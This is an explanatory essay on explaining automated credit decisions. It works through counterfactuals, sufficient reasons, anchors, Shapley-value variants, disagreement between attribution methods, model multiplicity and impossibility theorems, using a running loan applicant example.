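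Another reply is to search only among changes that people can make. A lender can set limits so that age never decreases, years at an address can only increase with time, and income stays between 1,000 and 6,000 euros. This removes absurd advice, but the lender still needs to know what is possible for this applicant, which may depend on her health or whether she cares for a relative. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because a lender that wants to respect her autonomy must first pry into her life. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses how to fit such limits to the individual.

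Restricting the search to features people can change can also hide discrimination. The law students' counterfactuals showed that race played a role only because the search was free to change it. If the search had excluded race because nobody can change it, the counterfactuals would have given practical advice about exam scores but hidden that role. An auditor should therefore run the search without these limits, even if applicants only see the results with them.

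The most ambitious reply is to model causes, as Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in a 2021 paper on moving from counterfactual explanations to interventions. A *causal model* describes which features affect which others, so a program can work out everything that follows from an action. Suppose Ana gets a raise and stays at her address for another year, and each extra thousand euros of monthly income lets her cut her debt by two thousand in that time. Each extra thousand is then worth 70 points, 50 for the income and 20 for the lower debt. The extra year brings her to 290 points, so she needs 60 more, and an income of about 2,860 euros is enough. The effect runs in only one direction, since paying off debt doesn't raise her salary. A program that used only the correlation between the two features would miss this.

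However, somebody has to know what causes what, and lenders mostly don't. Some research on recourse, meaning changes that an affected person can make to get a different outcome, now addresses this gap, such as *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026). A more modest improvement is to list what has to stay the same. In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), a counterfactual explanation includes values to hold fixed as well as the value to change. Ana's letter could add "provided you are still at the same address", which would prevent the worst misunderstanding.

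Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. They thought causal models were too hard to build and to explain to laypeople, and unnecessary for the important task of finding errors. If the lender has recorded Ana's debt as 12,000 euros when she owes 5,000, a letter saying that 5,500 would have been low enough shows her that she was refused because of the mistake. Correcting a record has no side effects, so the simple counterfactual is exactly right for this purpose, but it is at best a rough guide for planning her next two years.

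### Rules that settle the outcome

A counterfactual describes what would have changed the refusal. Ana could also ask which facts about her were enough to guarantee it. A *sufficient reason* is a set of her feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever her other features are, and removing any value from the set would lose that guarantee. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced the idea under the name "PI-explanation".

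To find Ana's, start with all three of her values and try to drop them one at a time:

- Drop income. An applicant with her debt and her one year of residence, but an income of 6,000 euros, scores 485 and passes. Income has to stay.
- Drop debt. An applicant with her income and residence but no debt scores 405 and passes. Debt has to stay.
- Drop years at address. An applicant with her income and debt scores 280 plus 5 per year, so even ten years give only 330. Years can go.

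Her income of 2,000 euros and debt of 12,000 are together a sufficient reason for the refusal. Because lower income and higher debt always count against an applicant in the formula, the lender could also state a general rule that it refuses anyone who earns 2,000 euros or less and owes 12,000 or more.

Some decisions have several sufficient reasons. An applicant who earns 6,000 euros, has no debt and has lived at the same address for ten years passes for two reasons. Having no debt is enough by itself, since even an income of 1,000 and no time at the address would give 350. The income and the ten years are also enough together, since they would give 350 even with a debt of 30,000. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason and note that it can have a very large number. They reserve the word "because" for decisions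 with exactly one. By that standard, the lender can say that it refused Ana because of her income and debt, but for the approved applicant it would have to list both reasons or pick one, without using "because".

They also give a precise meaning to "even if". Because of her income and debt, the lender would have refused Ana even if she had lived at her address for ten years. She can learn from this that waiting won't help, which she couldn't learn from a counterfactual about income.

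Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are closely related. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes the smallest sets of features that could reverse a decision if their values changed. Ana has two such sets, income alone and debt alone. Each sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every set, because otherwise changing the features in the omitted set could reverse the decision while the reason still held. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason exactly if it appears in one of these smallest sets.

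Years at address appears in neither, so Marques-Silva would call it irrelevant to Ana's refusal. Yet both notices she might have received under Regulation B listed it, and its Shapley value for the yes-or-no decision was −1/6. He argues that factor weights are misleading when they give weight to irrelevant features. But calling years at address irrelevant can also mislead Ana, because with five years at her address she would need a raise of only 900 euros instead of 1,300. Years at address can't reverse the refusal by itself, and the smallest sets omit it because income can reverse the refusal without it.

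Marques-Silva also objects to the idea that people can explain a supposedly readable model's decisions just by reading it. A decision tree tests a series of features and follows a branch for each result, so the obvious explanation is the list of results along the way. In one of his examples, the tree tests five features, but two of them are enough to determine the outcome. He cites a proof that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. He concedes that one could argue it matters little in a small tree, but it means that even a readable model may need some computation to yield a short and correct reason.

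### Exact and sampled rules

For Ana's formula, each check takes a line of arithmetic. For a complicated model, a program has to check whether any possible input with the fixed values gets a different outcome. Exact methods use automated reasoning software, which either finds an exception or proves there is none. According to Marques-Silva, this is practical for decision trees, random forests and several other kinds of model, but not yet for large neural networks. *FAME* (2026) extends the approach by using an approximation of the network. It produces explanations for a type of image classifier on which exact methods become intractable.

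The alternative is to test a sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, who had earlier developed LIME, look for a rule that nearly always comes with the same output. A rule A that holds for the case x is an *anchor* if

P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly drawn variant of the case and τ is the required precision, which they set at 0.95. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it runs the model on enough variants to tell which candidate is most precise, and it stops when it is confident that the rule meets the standard. If several rules qualify, it prefers the one that applies to the most cases.

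Anchors are short and easy to apply. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for one model to predict that a loan would go bad. They also used anchors to find flaws. A program that answered questions about a photograph answered "dog" to almost any question starting with "What", including one about a toenail in a flowchart.

However, an anchor can leave out an important factor. Suppose 96 of every 100 applicants who earn 2,000 euros have enough debt to be refused. "Income of 2,000 euros" is then an anchor for Ana's refusal, even though someone with her income and no debt would get the loan. An exact method would have included Ana's debt in the explanation.

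Marques-Silva reports tests of how often anchors are incorrect for boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees. He counts an anchor as incorrect if any possible input satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. On a set of loan data, only 3.0% of anchors were incorrect, but on four other datasets between 80.5% and 99.7% were. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared a verified method for neural networks with Anchors and another sampling method. The sampled explanations were quicker to compute, but at most 25% of them were sufficient.

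These numbers look bad partly because they measure anchors against a stricter standard than the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues set. The tests also count every combination of values as possible, including ones no real applicant would have, and Marques-Silva acknowledges that later work found fewer errors on average when it accounted for background knowledge. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) builds such knowledge into the exact definition, so that a reason only has to hold for inputs that can occur. Anchors are good enough for a loan officer who wants to predict what the program will usually do, but 95% is a poor standard for a letter to Ana, because the exceptions are the people with her income who got the loan.

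### Explaining by example

The lender could show Ana another case instead of features or rules. The simplest choice is her nearest neighbour with a different outcome. Suppose that is Ben, who earns 3,000 euros, owes 11,000, has lived at his address for four years, scored 360 and got a loan. If the spread for years at address is 3, his distance from Ana is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25.

Ben is further from Ana than the computed change to her income, which was 1.3 away, but because he is a real person, his combination of income, debt and residence is clearly possible. However, Ana can't tell which of the three differences got him the loan. His longer residence mattered, since he would have scored 345 with only one year, but his lower debt didn't, since he would have scored exactly 350 with hers. His case also doesn't show how he reached his position. Barocas and colleagues suggest collecting data on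 the paths that refused applicants actually took to later approval, which would be more useful to Ana than the details of someone who was never refused.

The nearest cases illustrate what the formula used by Ana's lender does, but they don't show how it reached its decision, because it doesn't compare applicants with each other. They are a faithful explanation for programs that decide by looking up the most similar past cases and copying the majority outcome.

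A *prototype* is a case that represents a group. A program can choose a handful of refused applicants so that every other refused applicant is close to one of them. Ana might see one who earns 2,000 euros, owes 15,000 and has lived at the same address for two years. A few prototypes give an auditor a quick impression of whom the lender refuses. They are less useful for applicants near the threshold, because typical cases tend to be far from it, and for unusual applicants, who may not resemble any prototype.

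*Influential training cases* are the past borrowers who most affected the model. A developer can measure a borrower's influence by removing them from the data, fitting the model again and rescoring Ana. Suppose removing a borrower who defaulted on a large debt changes the formula's number for debt from −10 to −9.5. Ana's score would rise by 6 points to 291, so that borrower's influence on it is −6 points. Refitting a large model for every borrower takes too long, so researchers usually estimate how the result would change if a case counted slightly more or less.

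This is mainly a tool for developers. If the default was a clerical error, they can correct it and refit the model, whereas a list of features would not have revealed the error. Ana would learn little, because each borrower in a large dataset usually has a tiny influence and she cannot change any of them.

Any example taken from a real person puts that person's privacy at risk. If the lender shows Ben's case to Ana, it discloses his income and debt, and leaving out his name may not protect him if they live in the same small town. An influential training case may also disclose that someone defaulted. The lender can blur the numbers or invent a similar applicant, but then Ana no longer knows that anyone like this exists, and knowing that was the main advantage of a real example over a computed counterfactual. Real examples are therefore easier to justify for a developer or auditor who already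 has access to the data than for an applicant.

Each format leaves a different question open:

| Format | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factor weights | How far did each feature move the output from a reference point? | Why this reference point, and what would change the outcome? |
| Principal reasons | Which factors counted most against the person? | How much did each one count? |
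| Counterfactual explanation | Which change to the inputs would have changed the outcome? | Can the person make this change, and what else would it affect? |
| Sufficient reason | Which of the person's values settle the outcome whatever the others are? | How far would these values have to change? |
| Anchor | Which conditions nearly always come with this outcome? | What is different about the exceptions? |
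| Nearest case | What happened to someone similar? | Which of the differences mattered? |
| Prototype | What does a typical case with this outcome look like? | Where is the line between the outcomes? |
| Influential training case | Which past cases shaped this output? | Which of the person's own features mattered? |

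## Why do explanations of the same decision disagree?

A list of factor weights and a counterfactual differ because they are answers to different questions. Disagreement is more troubling when two programs compute different factor weights for the same model and applicant. It is also troubling when a lender retrains its model on the same data, gets an equally accurate one, and has to give refused applicants different reasons.

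### Two Shapley values for one output

A model might have two features and output only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In all the data, x₂ equals x₁. The features could be an applicant's salary as reported on her tax return and on her payslips, each measured as the difference from the average, so both have a mean of 0. For this applicant, both are 10. The model outputs 10, and the explanation's weights have to divide those 10 points between the two salary figures.

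SHAP explanations of the same decision can differ depending on how the program fills in missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as the *conditional* variant, which fills them in based on the known features. The *interventional* variant ignores any links between known and missing features and draws the missing values from the whole population.

| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
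|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ | 0 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

In the interventional column, x₁ adds 10 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the weights are 10 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever salary comes first adds 10, because it reveals the other, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each salary a weight of 5.

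The case for 10 and 0 is that the model ignores x₂, so if the applicant corrected an error in her payslips, her score would not change. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls explaining a model to loan applicants a "true to the model" task, and shows that interventional values are the better guide to changing the model's prediction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also prefers them for loan applicants. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar example with two yes-or-no features and considers the conditional weights misleading.

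The argument for 5 and 5 is that the 0 in the row for x₂ alone comes from running the model on people who don't exist, with a payslip salary of 10 and a different salary on their tax return. This does no harm when f = x₁. But the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives every real applicant the same score as x₁ does, and its interventional weights are 30 and −20, while its conditional weights are still 5 and 5. Someone who cares how a model treats real people may not want an explanation that depends on its scores for impossible combinations of salaries.

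Conditional weights can also expose a proxy. If x₁ is an applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ her ethnicity, a weight of 0 for ethnicity describes the formula correctly but doesn't help an auditor looking for redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about indirect influence and finds serious drawbacks in both variants. The interventional variant feeds the model unrealistic inputs, and the conditional variant needs a further model of how the features are related, which may be wrong.

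Scientists may have another reason to prefer the conditional variant. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports that this variant identified more of the truly relevant features in biological data when the model used only a few of them. The interventional variant did better when the researchers used a model that itself spreads credit across correlated features.

The gap narrows as the features become less correlated. If the two salaries have equal variance and are linearly related with correlation r, the conditional weights for this applicant are 10 − 5r and 5r. The weights are 7 and 3 when r is 0.6, and 10 and 0 when r is 0. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) states more generally that the variants agree when features are uncorrelated.

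Researchers have not agreed on a default variant of Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, others prefer conditional ones for managing risk, and at least four different quantities are called Shapley values. For a letter to Ana, the interventional variant seems the better choice, because she wants to know how the lender's model used her numbers. But if the letter only mentions "SHAP", she can't tell which variant the lender used.

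### Six methods on the same predictions

Shapley values are only one family of weights, and practitioners tend to use several. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

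Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, which Ana's formula illustrates. A *gradient* explanation gives the number of points that one more unit of each feature would add, which is 50 for income, −10 for debt and 5 for years at address. Her Shapley values for the same features, relative to the average applicant, were −50, −70 and −20. Both explanations are right, because more income would raise her score and her below-average income lowers it relative to the average applicant's. In the table, the first four measures use the top two features of each explanation and the last two use all three.

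| Measure | What it counts | Gradient against Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both explanations | 2 of 2 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same position | 0 of 2 |
| Sign agreement | Those that have the same sign | 1 of 2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those that have the same position and sign | 0 of 2 |
| Rank correlation | How similar the two orders are, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
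| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets: 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news sentences, and photographs. For a neural network fitted to the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 features where the COMPAS data has 7. On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

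For photographs, agreement between explanation methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches of an image, ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the gradient-based methods, score single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.001.

On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, but this is less alarming because they answer different questions, as the two explanations of Ana's score do. Krishna and colleagues had no independent record of what the models relied on, so they could measure how the methods differed but not determine which was wrong.

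In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed and Kernel SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and almost another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, which may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

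In the paper, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. These responses came from only 14 people, the participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. The finding is believable, but the percentage is too imprecise to repeat without the sample size.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer set how much agreement to aim for. This may be useful for monitoring a model, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can share a mistake. The training also changes the model that makes the decisions in order to make its explanations more consistent.

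### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Even if everyone used the same explanation method, a lender could get different explanations by retraining its model. In the example with the two salaries, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ give every applicant the same score, so they are equally accurate. Yet the interventional weights are 10 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 10 for the second. Researchers use the terms *model multiplicity* and *Rashomon effect* for the existence of many such models.

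Real features are rarely identical, but many are nearly identical, so the model a lender gets can depend on the *random seed*, a number that determines, for example, which rows of data the training program samples at each step.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about this situation. They are independent researchers, and their paper is a preprint dated 22 May 2026, so readers should not assume that referees have checked it. The theorem concerns rankings of features by their importance in a model as a whole, such as the average size of their Shapley values. It considers three demands on a ranking:

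- *Faithful*: if a model gives feature j more weight than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could have produced.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose that training can produce a model f that gives j more weight than k, and a model f′ that gives k more weight than j. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k above j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

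The proof is correct, and it relies only on the fact that one ranking can't match two models that rank the features differently. Its practical importance depends on how often equally good models differ in this way. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training program favours neither, each should rank above the other in half of all training runs, which is why Caraker and colleagues compare ranking such a pair to flipping a coin.

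To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets, using XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

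### How much the theorem and the survey show

The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of explanations that would change. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that is right at the 10% threshold. However, a stable pair can also be counted as unstable. By their calculation, this has a 7.5% chance of happening to a pair that only 5% of models would reverse. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would be counted as unstable about 79% of the time. Datasets with many features can have hundreds of correlated pairs, which probably explains part of the 93%.

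The even chance of a reversal applies only to features that are both correlated and about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order of importance in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature mattered more than the other. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, none of them unstable.

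The paper's credit example is overstated. It claims that when income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85, income can rank as the top driver in half of all training runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. In the paper's test on artificial credit data with a correlation of 0.99, the two changed places 8% of the time.

The preprint also reports 305 theorems checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. AI coding agents wrote most of them, which is not a problem in itself because Lean checks every proof the same way. The checking exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions. But Lean confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and some of the assumptions fit real models badly. One implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.95, the one a tree model happens to favour gets about 10 times as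 many splits as the other. In the preprint's own experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6. The central theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, and the preprint describes its numerical bounds as orders of magnitude.

A ranking may also not need to be stable in their sense. Ana's lender used one model to refuse her, and a ranking for that model can be both faithful and complete. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the set of models a lender could have had, and that a fixed model gives the same ranking every time. Instability becomes a practical problem when the lender retrains its model, or when an auditor trains a copy to check the lender's claims.

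The choice of model can change the main reason given to many refused applicants. In a preprint's simulation with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the top reason for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants depended on which model the lender used. The applicants were artificial, and the preprint also describes a credit model for which no reasons changed at similar correlations, so this percentage isn't a reliable estimate for real lenders.

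### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains multiple models, usually 25, and averages each feature's importance across them. Features with the same average importance are tied. On artificial data, this reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Averages of 25 models still reversed the pair of tumour measurements 30% of the time, compared with 45% for single models. The preprint reports no reversals for averages of 50, but it used only 50 models in total, so there was no separate average of 50 to compare with. The preprint's own formula suggests that this pair needs averages of about 120 models.

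A more basic problem is that an averaged explanation no longer describes the model that made the decision. Averaging over the two salary models gives weights of 5 and 5. If the lender uses only x₁, a notice that also names x₂ gives the applicant a reason that played no part in her refusal. Regulation B requires each reason to be a factor that the lender scored, so such a notice could be unlawful as well as unfaithful. The conditional variant gave the same weights for a single model, for much the same reason. In both cases, the weights describe the information in the data rather than the lender's formula.

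DASH leaves the deployed model as it is. A lender could instead score applicants with the average of all 25 models. Because Shapley values add up across models, the average of the 25 sets of weights would be an exact explanation of the applicant's score. The lender would have to run 25 models for every application, and the yes-or-no outcome would still need its own calculation.

### Who chooses the explanation

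When developers debug a model, or a company works with doctors to build a skin cancer detection program the doctors will use, everyone wants the most informative explanation and can investigate if two methods disagree. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such situations cooperative. They call a refused loan *adversarial*, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the lender would rather she couldn't. A lender that expects a challenge has little incentive to reveal how its model works.

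When explanations of a decision disagree, the lender can choose which one to give without lying. Two Shapley variants, two comparison groups and two equally accurate models can produce up to eight sets of weights for the same refusal, each correct by its own definition. If seven of them rank the applicant's neighbourhood among the most important factors, the lender can send her the eighth, and she will not see the others.

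An outside examiner may not be able to do much about this disagreement. Bordt and colleagues argue that, at best, she can test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and all eight explanations may pass that test. If she has enough access to examine the model properly, she would do better to test its decisions directly than to study explanations of them.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial contexts. This goes too far for a case like Ana's, because she can still use her notice to spot a wrong record, whatever the lender's motives. A lender that sends thousands of letters also has practical reasons to use one method for all of them rather than the most convenient one for each applicant. But it can still choose a method that rarely reveals an embarrassing factor, and it has a real incentive to do so, even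 if nobody knows how many lenders act on it.

### Limiting the choice

A regulator could require lenders to commit to one explanation method before they make any decisions. The rule would have to specify the Shapley variant, the reference group and even the amount of sampling, which can also affect the explanation. Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on a single neural network, changing only the cases it used as a reference sample. With 50 cases, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 4% with 200 cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a reporting checklist for such methods.

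Requiring a lender to choose its explanation method in advance stops it from picking one after seeing the explanations, though it doesn't ensure that the method is right. The rule also has to cover the choice of model. Otherwise a lender could train 25 models, look at the reasons generated for each, and deploy the one whose reasons are easiest to defend.

Reporting ties is a smaller change. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a notice could describe income and the debt-to-income ratio as jointly the main risk factors. A list of up to four reasons often has room for both. To avoid the problem with averages, the lender can take its reasons from the model it used and add that an equally accurate model might have ranked them differently. That sentence would be useful to an auditor, but Ana might not know what to do with it.

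Bordt and colleagues say that anyone unwilling to give the lender any discretion has to forbid black boxes and require models that are readable or otherwise constrained. This helps, but the lender still has some choices. Ana's formula is fully readable, yet the reasons in her notice still depended on whom the lender compared her with. Readable models also have equally accurate alternatives. Lasso, a common way of fitting short formulas, tends to keep one of two closely correlated features and drop the other, and a slight difference in the data can change which one it keeps. But if the lender publishes the formula, applicants can see which feature it includes and work out the weights for any comparison they like.

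## What can no explanation format guarantee?

A published formula leaves nothing out, but most applicants get a much shorter explanation. Several proofs show that short or simple explanations cannot do certain things, whatever format a lender picks. Each proof relies on assumptions, some of which are easy to avoid.

### The length of a notice

Suppose a lender has 20 standard reasons and lists between one and four of them in order of importance. It can write

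20 + 20 × 19 + 20 × 19 × 18 + 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 123,520

different notices. If its application form has 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. If the lender refused all of them, there would be about 8.5 sets of answers per notice, so at least one notice would have to serve nine or more different cases.

Such notices therefore lose information however they are worded, but the calculation doesn't show that anyone needs the lost information. If one question is about bankruptcy, and the lender automatically refuses everyone who answers yes, then "bankruptcy" is a correct and sufficient explanation for 524,288 sets of answers. An applicant also doesn't need the notice to find out what she wrote on the form. If the lender allowed a fifth reason, it would have 1,984,000 possible notices, enough to give each set of answers its own. But if it used the order of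 the reasons only to number the sets, the notices would preserve all the information without explaining the decisions.

The loss matters when people with the same notice need different advice. An applicant who earns 2,500 euros, owes 9,000 and has lived at her address for one year scores 340 with Ana's lender. When she is compared with the average applicant, she gets the same reasons as Ana in the same order: debt, income, length of residence. But she would have got the loan if she had owed 1,000 euros less, while Ana would have had to owe 6,500 less. The lender could show this difference by adding each applicant's score and the pass mark to the reasons.

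### What weights reveal about nearby cases

Factor weights are numbers, so they can carry more information than a list of reasons. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether people can use a feature's weight to predict what would happen if that feature changed a little. They consider methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference group, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each weight depends only on that feature's own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

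A model with one feature can show the problem. Suppose two lenders score people only by their years at their current address. In the reference group, half the applicants have just moved in and half have lived at their address for ten years.

| Years at address | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from lender A | 350 | 290 | 300 | 310 | 350 |
| Score from lender B | 350 | 310 | 300 | 290 | 350 |

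Someone with five years scores 300 with both lenders, and the average in the reference group is 350, so any complete method must give her years a weight of −50 in both cases. Yet one more year would gain her 10 points with lender A and lose her 10 with lender B. Weights can also differ when small changes have the same effect. If a third lender matched A between four and six years but gave only 250 points at zero and at ten, the weight on her years would be +50.

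The general theorem has two conditions. Part of the reference group must lie outside the range of changes that the person is asking about, as it does here. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in one way inside that range and in a different way outside it, which even fairly small neural networks can do. Now suppose someone uses the weight to decide between two claims about the model, such as "more years help" and "more years hurt". The *specificity* of her decision rule is its lowest chance of being right across all models for which the first claim is true. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance across all models for which the second is true. For any complete and linear method, and any rule that uses only the weights,

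specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can beat guessing in the worst case. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many, because a model that ignores the other features must give this one the same weight as if it were alone.

The theorem is about what follows when an explanation method has both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Telling people which reference group the lender used, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends, doesn't remove the limit, because the theorem holds even when they know it.

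The theorem is about the worst case, which may not describe the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 cases, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down. They checked whether the explanations' weights could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

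The test about raising a feature uses the rule that a high weight is a sign that raising the feature would increase the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues also find in published work. Ana's formula would do badly on this test too, since her weight for income is negative although more income would raise her score. The experiment is good evidence that people shouldn't use the sign of a weight to tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, but it doesn't show that the weights are useless to someone who also knows the averages. For a weighted sum, that person can divide Ana's −70 for debt by the 7,000 euros between her debt and the average to get the exact effect, −10 points per thousand euros.

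One way around the theorem is to use a simpler type of model. If a lender needs more flexibility than a weighted sum allows, it can still train a neural network so that more income never lowers the score. Applicants then know the direction of income's effect, but not its size, before anyone computes a weight.

Another is to compare the person with someone more like her. Bilodeau and colleagues study a class of curves, axⁿ − x with a random number a, that is too simple for their main theorem to cover. They report that at x = 1, the sign of the weight contradicts the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. This holds only under a further condition, such as a reference group that averages zero. If n is 2 and everyone in the reference group is at 0.9, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) drops the background population and instead divides up the change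 in output from a case to a chosen counterfactual. This could show Ana how each part of a plan contributes to the 65 points she needs, but not what a different plan would do.

The most reliable solution is to run the model again instead of inferring the answer from weights. To find out whether a debt of 5,500 euros would have been enough, the lender can enter 5,500 and look at the result. Broader questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing any of ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and she knows a limit on how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That takes little compute for ten features, but the number of runs grows exponentially as features are added. Running the model also requires access to it, which Ana doesn't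 have.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It addresses this limit by giving weights to groups of features instead of single features.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the problem to other formats. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this definition, counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model's output changes smoothly, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree. Ana's counterfactual is still true, but if she knows only that the model is smooth, learning that a debt of 5,500 euros would have been enough doesn't guarantee that 5,400 would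 have been.

This result depends on the recipient knowing little about the model. Ana could reconstruct her lender's rule from three counterfactuals because she knew it was a weighted sum. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. A lender that won't publish its model could therefore make its letters more useful by disclosing the type of model it uses and the restrictions built into it.

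### Advice that changes smoothly

People who are nearly identical might expect nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that meeting this expectation can conflict with giving everyone advice that works. Their example is a website that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness.

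Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The website accepts the picture if x is at most −1 or at least 1, and the user can change x by up to 1.5. The advice is a number, negative for "darken the background" and positive for "lighten it". At x = −0.9, a small darkening is enough, while lightening would require a change of 1.9, so the advice must be negative. At x = 0.9, it must be positive for the same reason. If the advice changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, even though every rejected picture here can be fixed.

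The zero has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where both directions work for the user. The method can't switch from one direction to the other without either a jump or a gap.

The general theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, except for trivial goals such as one the person has already reached. For each such goal, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can be both continuous and *recourse sensitive*. A recourse-sensitive method gives advice that points towards a sufficient change whenever the person can make one. The theorem covers counterfactual explanations too, because the difference between the real and the altered input is also a list of numbers, one per feature. They always provide recourse if it exists, so for these models their advice must sometimes change abruptly after a tiny change in the input.

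Fokkema and colleagues also tested existing methods on the picture checker. For one rejected picture, a version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive weight, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative one, and the other methods gave zeros. None of these explanations helps, because lightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

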